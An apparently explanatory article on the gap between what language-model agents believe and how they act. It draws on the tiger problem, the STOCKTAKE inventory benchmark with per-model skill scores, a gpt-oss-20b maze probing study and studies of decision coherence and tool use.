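This is how much better the agent could expect to do if it learned the true state before choosing. L and I add up to the full regret, the agent's expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows the state.

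Suppose an agent in the tiger problem assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and only the reward for its next action counts. Someone who knew where the tiger was would open the door without the tiger and get a reward of +10.

| Action | Expected reward | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information | Full regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Open the right-hand door | −6.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 16.5 |
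| Open the left-hand door | −83.5 | 82.5 | 11 | 93.5 |

The value of perfect information is 11 in every row because it depends on the belief, not on the action. An agent that listens makes the best available choice and still falls 11 short of one that could see behind the doors. A benchmark that compares agents with a reference policy that sees the hidden state therefore penalises them for this ignorance as well as for their mistakes. Only the 5.5 comes from acting against the belief. That loss would be larger over a longer game, because an agent that listens keeps what it has learned, whereas opening a door restarts the game.

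The gap can be zero even when the belief is wrong. Suppose the agent's hearing is 85% accurate, but the agent thinks it is 99% accurate. After one sound its belief is 0.99. Under that belief, opening the right-hand door is worth 8.9, so the gap is zero if the agent opens it. At the actual accuracy of 85%, opening the door scores 5.5 less on average than listening again.

### Twenty-six weeks of orders

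The calculation is easy in a simple puzzle because the payoffs and the correct belief are known. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a longer task in which a program can still compute the correct belief. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to minimize total cost. Six hidden processes affect that cost: demand, the main supplier's reliability, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each can switch between normal and troubled states, regardless of what the agent does.

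Every week the agent sees noisy signs of these processes, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. Some signs are misleading. The supplier's scorecard makes the supplier look one level healthier than it is, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Each unit in storage or in transit costs $1 a week, and each missed sale costs $20. An agent that spots trouble early can therefore deal with it cheaply.

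The agent must write an explanation with every order. GPT-5 mini, which doesn't see the true state, reads the explanation and lists which of the six problems the agent claims are happening that week. This gives a record of stated beliefs alongside the record of costs.

Because orders can't change the hidden processes, one random seed fixes all 26 weeks of events in advance, and every model can face the same ones. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds and compared each run with two programs. The simple rule ignores all the signs of trouble and orders enough each week to bring stock, including units in transit, up to about 93. The oracle sees the same weekly report as the agent and updates an exact belief about each process. It then samples about 200 possible futures from those beliefs, tries out a short list of actions on them, and takes the cheapest. The skill score is

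skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of oracle)

On one seed, the rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, for a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden failures named | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Median skill | Seeds where it beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
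| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed trouble about equally well, and the two with the lowest skill noticed it slightly sooner than the others. Yet on average those two did worse than a rule that uses no signs of trouble. DeepSeek beat the rule on more than half the seeds, but a minority of very poor runs pulled its average below zero.

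Each model ran each seed only once, in July 2026, and at least three of the four models now have successors. The seeds are also atypical, because Deb and Krishnan discarded those on which the rule and the oracle cost nearly the same.

### Too little and too much

The transcripts contain errors in both directions. On the seed in the example above, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the port congestion in week 16 and immediately skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it again ordered nothing, citing the 104 units already on the way. Those units were delayed by the congestion it had identified. It was out of stock for four weeks in a row, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The oracle kept placing modest orders during the congestion, and they arrived as it cleared.

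DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week closure of the canal. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew units in, and ordered 80 more by sea, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit. After the canal reopened, it still had to store the extra stock. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

A single model can make both mistakes. On each of the nine seeds where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the rule, its air freight spending exceeded the gap between them. About nine in ten of those air orders came during an actual disruption, so it was overpaying to solve real problems.

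GPT-5.4 seems to have done too little about problems it named in its explanations, though some of these omissions may have been sensible. On 87% of the seeds with a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate, and on 63% of the seeds with a serious quality problem, it never paid for an inspection. Fixing the rate after a spike has begun locks in the high price. An inspection costs $40 and catches about 70% of the defective units, which make up at most 6% of a delivery. In a delivery of 20 units, it would catch at most about 0.84 defective units on average, saving up to $29 in rework and missed sales. By these figures, an inspection pays for itself only in deliveries of more than about 27 units.

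Deb and Krishnan measured these patterns only for Claude and GPT-5.4. Their view that DeepSeek and Grok overspent on protection fits the high costs, but they based it on reading transcripts rather than on a breakdown of spending.

### Why noticing trouble goes with running out

Deb and Krishnan also calculate a "knowing-doing rate", the share of correctly diagnosed weeks in which the agent still ran out of stock. When trouble lasted for many weeks, the rate was between 34% and 43%. But the same models ran out less often in the troubled weeks that they did *not* diagnose, so the rate does not reliably show how often a model knew what was wrong and failed to act.

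| Model | Ran out, trouble diagnosed | Ran out, trouble missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |

A correct diagnosis surely doesn't cause a shortage. The two more likely occur together because a severe disruption is easier to notice and also harder to withstand. Timing matters too, because an order sent by sea today can't prevent a shortage next week. Some shortages are also worth accepting because preventing them would cost more. Claude Sonnet 5 had its best skill score, 0.70, on the seeds with long-lasting disruptions, where it also ran out of stock most often. The skill score is therefore a better measure of how well a model acted than how often it ran out.

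### What the oracle knows and the agent doesn't

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, not at working out the hidden state. The oracle makes this more plausible than a reference with access to the true state would, because the oracle has to infer the state from the same reports as the agent. But Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the oracle has an advantage, since it calculates with the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words.

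For example, port congestion has an 85% chance of lasting another week, up to a limit of eight weeks. The oracle has this information, but the agent doesn't. When Claude Sonnet 5 skipped its order in week 16, it planned to look again "once conditions hopefully ease". It had named the right problem but may have badly underestimated how long it would last, which matters a great deal because orders take three weeks to arrive. The grading still counts the agent's belief as correct because it checks only whether the agent named the problem, not how likely the agent thought the problem was or how long it expected the problem to last.

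The detection figures also leave out false alarms. A model that claimed every week that all six processes were in trouble would catch every failure immediately. Nothing suggests that any model went that far, but Grok and DeepSeek may have been fast partly because they raised alarms too readily. False alarms would also explain some unnecessary spending.

STOCKTAKE is good evidence that the difference between the best and worst of these models doesn't come from failing to notice trouble. It is weaker evidence that their beliefs were good enough to act on. A version that gave the agent the true probabilities, or asked it how long it expected each problem to last, would better distinguish inaccurate beliefs from poor decisions.

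The oracle is also imperfect, since it considers only three order sizes and never buys the reports that would reveal the true state of the canal or the supplier. Models beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs. Even the simple rule beat it on one seed, so Deb and Krishnan left that seed out of the skill scores.

### A maze with nothing hidden

Okcu and colleagues test an agent that doesn't have to infer hidden state. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At every step, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key. This setup isolates how the agent uses information it has, but it can't test how well the agent infers hidden state.

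To calculate the belief-action gap, they needed both a belief and a set of preferences. They decoded the belief with probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. They estimated preferences from the agent's own choices, by giving each state a value g and assuming that

Pr(a | s) ∝ exp(g(s′))

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. They did this twice for each of 3,194 decisions, once with the model answering immediately and once after it had reasoned.

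| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Full regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning brought the actions closer to the decoded beliefs even though those beliefs became less certain, which doesn't fit the explanation that reasoning helps by giving the agent a clearer idea of where it is. The gap between actions and beliefs also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the decisions where every probe was right both times, so decoding errors don't explain the result.

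The agent had probably not become less certain of its position, though, because it could still attend to the grid in its prompt. After reasoning, the last few tokens may carry more information about the chosen move and less about the position. The probe's accuracy on exact position fell from 35% to 13%, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the higher value of perfect information reflects the probe's lower accuracy rather than greater uncertainty in the agent.

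How much the gap shrank is also uncertain. Okcu and colleagues fitted the preferences separately before and after reasoning. The fitted preferences predicted only 29% of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. Poorly fitted preferences can make perfectly consistent choices look inconsistent, so part of the improvement may come from a better fit.

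### When the choice is made

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. On average, its preferred move changed six times and then settled about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether the model correctly answered any of six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. In 66 of the 161 cases where it abandoned a best move for a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. But the questions don't cover the route to the goal, so many of the changes may have been planning errors.

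When the researchers added a sentence to the text stating that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model switched to it in every case where its confidence in its eventual move had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that confidence had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

Editing activations had much less effect. Pushing activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers had chosen these activations because they predicted how decided the model was, not where it believed it was. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that the model ignores its belief about the state. The added sentence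 doesn't test whether the model uses that belief either, because it names a move and gives no fact about the grid.

### Whether the measured belief is the one that matters

All these results are open to the objection that the belief researchers measure may not be the one that led to the action. If so, the apparent gap between belief and action may only be a gap between two measurements.

An explanation written alongside the action, as in STOCKTAKE, comes from the same run, but the model may have settled on the action before writing the explanation. In the maze, when the text contained a clear decision, the model's preferred move had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens. Asking about the belief in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did with their medical cases, prevents the question and the decision from influencing each other, but the model may form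 a different belief in the second conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probabilities generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same written reasoning than when each followed a separate attempt at the same case.

Supplying the payoffs removes the uncertainty about preferences. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gave six small models decisions with a penalty for each kind of error. If the penalty is 100 for helping a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to help one who then drops out, a model should offer help whenever it estimates the chance of dropping out at more than 100/1,100, or about 9%. Each model gave its probability and its decision in the same answer. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities. With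 step-by-step reasoning, three of the larger models cut this to between 5% and 8%.

This is the clearest evidence of a gap because it requires no probe and no assumptions about the model's goals. It still doesn't prove that the model acted on the probability it reported. When the models answered directly, mentioning the costs shifted their reported probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond ordinary sampling variation, even though the evidence was the same. A model could therefore look consistent by changing its belief to fit its decision, so a test of consistency should also record the belief before mentioning the costs.

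Training on the correct decision rule reduced both faults. After training with written reasoning, three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs came in a familiar form. But three of the six did worse than before training when the costs came in a form they had not practised, so they had only partly learned the general rule.

Decoding beliefs from a model's activations avoids relying on what the model writes, but a probe may find information that the model never uses. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to use such information. They trained probes to predict whether a small model needed a calculator or search tool, meaning that it had failed at least once in ten attempts without one. Forcing or blocking the tool call according to the probe cut the share of wrong decisions about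 tools by 35% to 77%. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the share fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. The activations evidently contained useful information that the model's tool decisions didn't reflect. This is a practical gain whether or not the information counts as a belief, but the information concerns the model's abilities rather than the state of the world.

Written reasoning narrows this kind of gap too. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning often judged correctly that it needed a tool and then didn't call one. Such cases were 42.6 percentage points more common than the opposite mismatch, but only 2.0 points more common in the reasoning version.

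### Reading a success rate

Most benchmarks report only how often an agent succeeds, which hides large differences in reward even in the tiger problem. An agent that opens a door after one sound succeeds 85% of the time, and one that waits for a lead of two sounds succeeds 97% of the time. Including the penalty for listening, the first agent averages −7.5 per game and the second about +4.0, even though both can have exactly the right belief when they open the door.

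A low score is therefore poor evidence that an agent misjudged the hidden state, just as losing payoffs in card and matrix games doesn't by itself show that a model misread its opponent. A good score doesn't reliably show that an agent tracked the state well unless the benchmark also reports what a policy that ignores the evidence would have scored. Grok and DeepSeek read the signs promptly, but only a comparison with the simple rule's costs shows that, on average, using those signs left them worse off than ignoring them.

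The missing information also affects what a developer should fix. Better estimates of port congestion might have helped Claude Sonnet 5 if it underestimated how long the port would take to clear. They probably wouldn't have helped DeepSeek much during the canal closure, because it had diagnosed the closure correctly before ordering four weeks' worth of extra stock. Similarly, in Battleship, software that improved the weaker models' questions hardly raised their scores until it also chose their shots.
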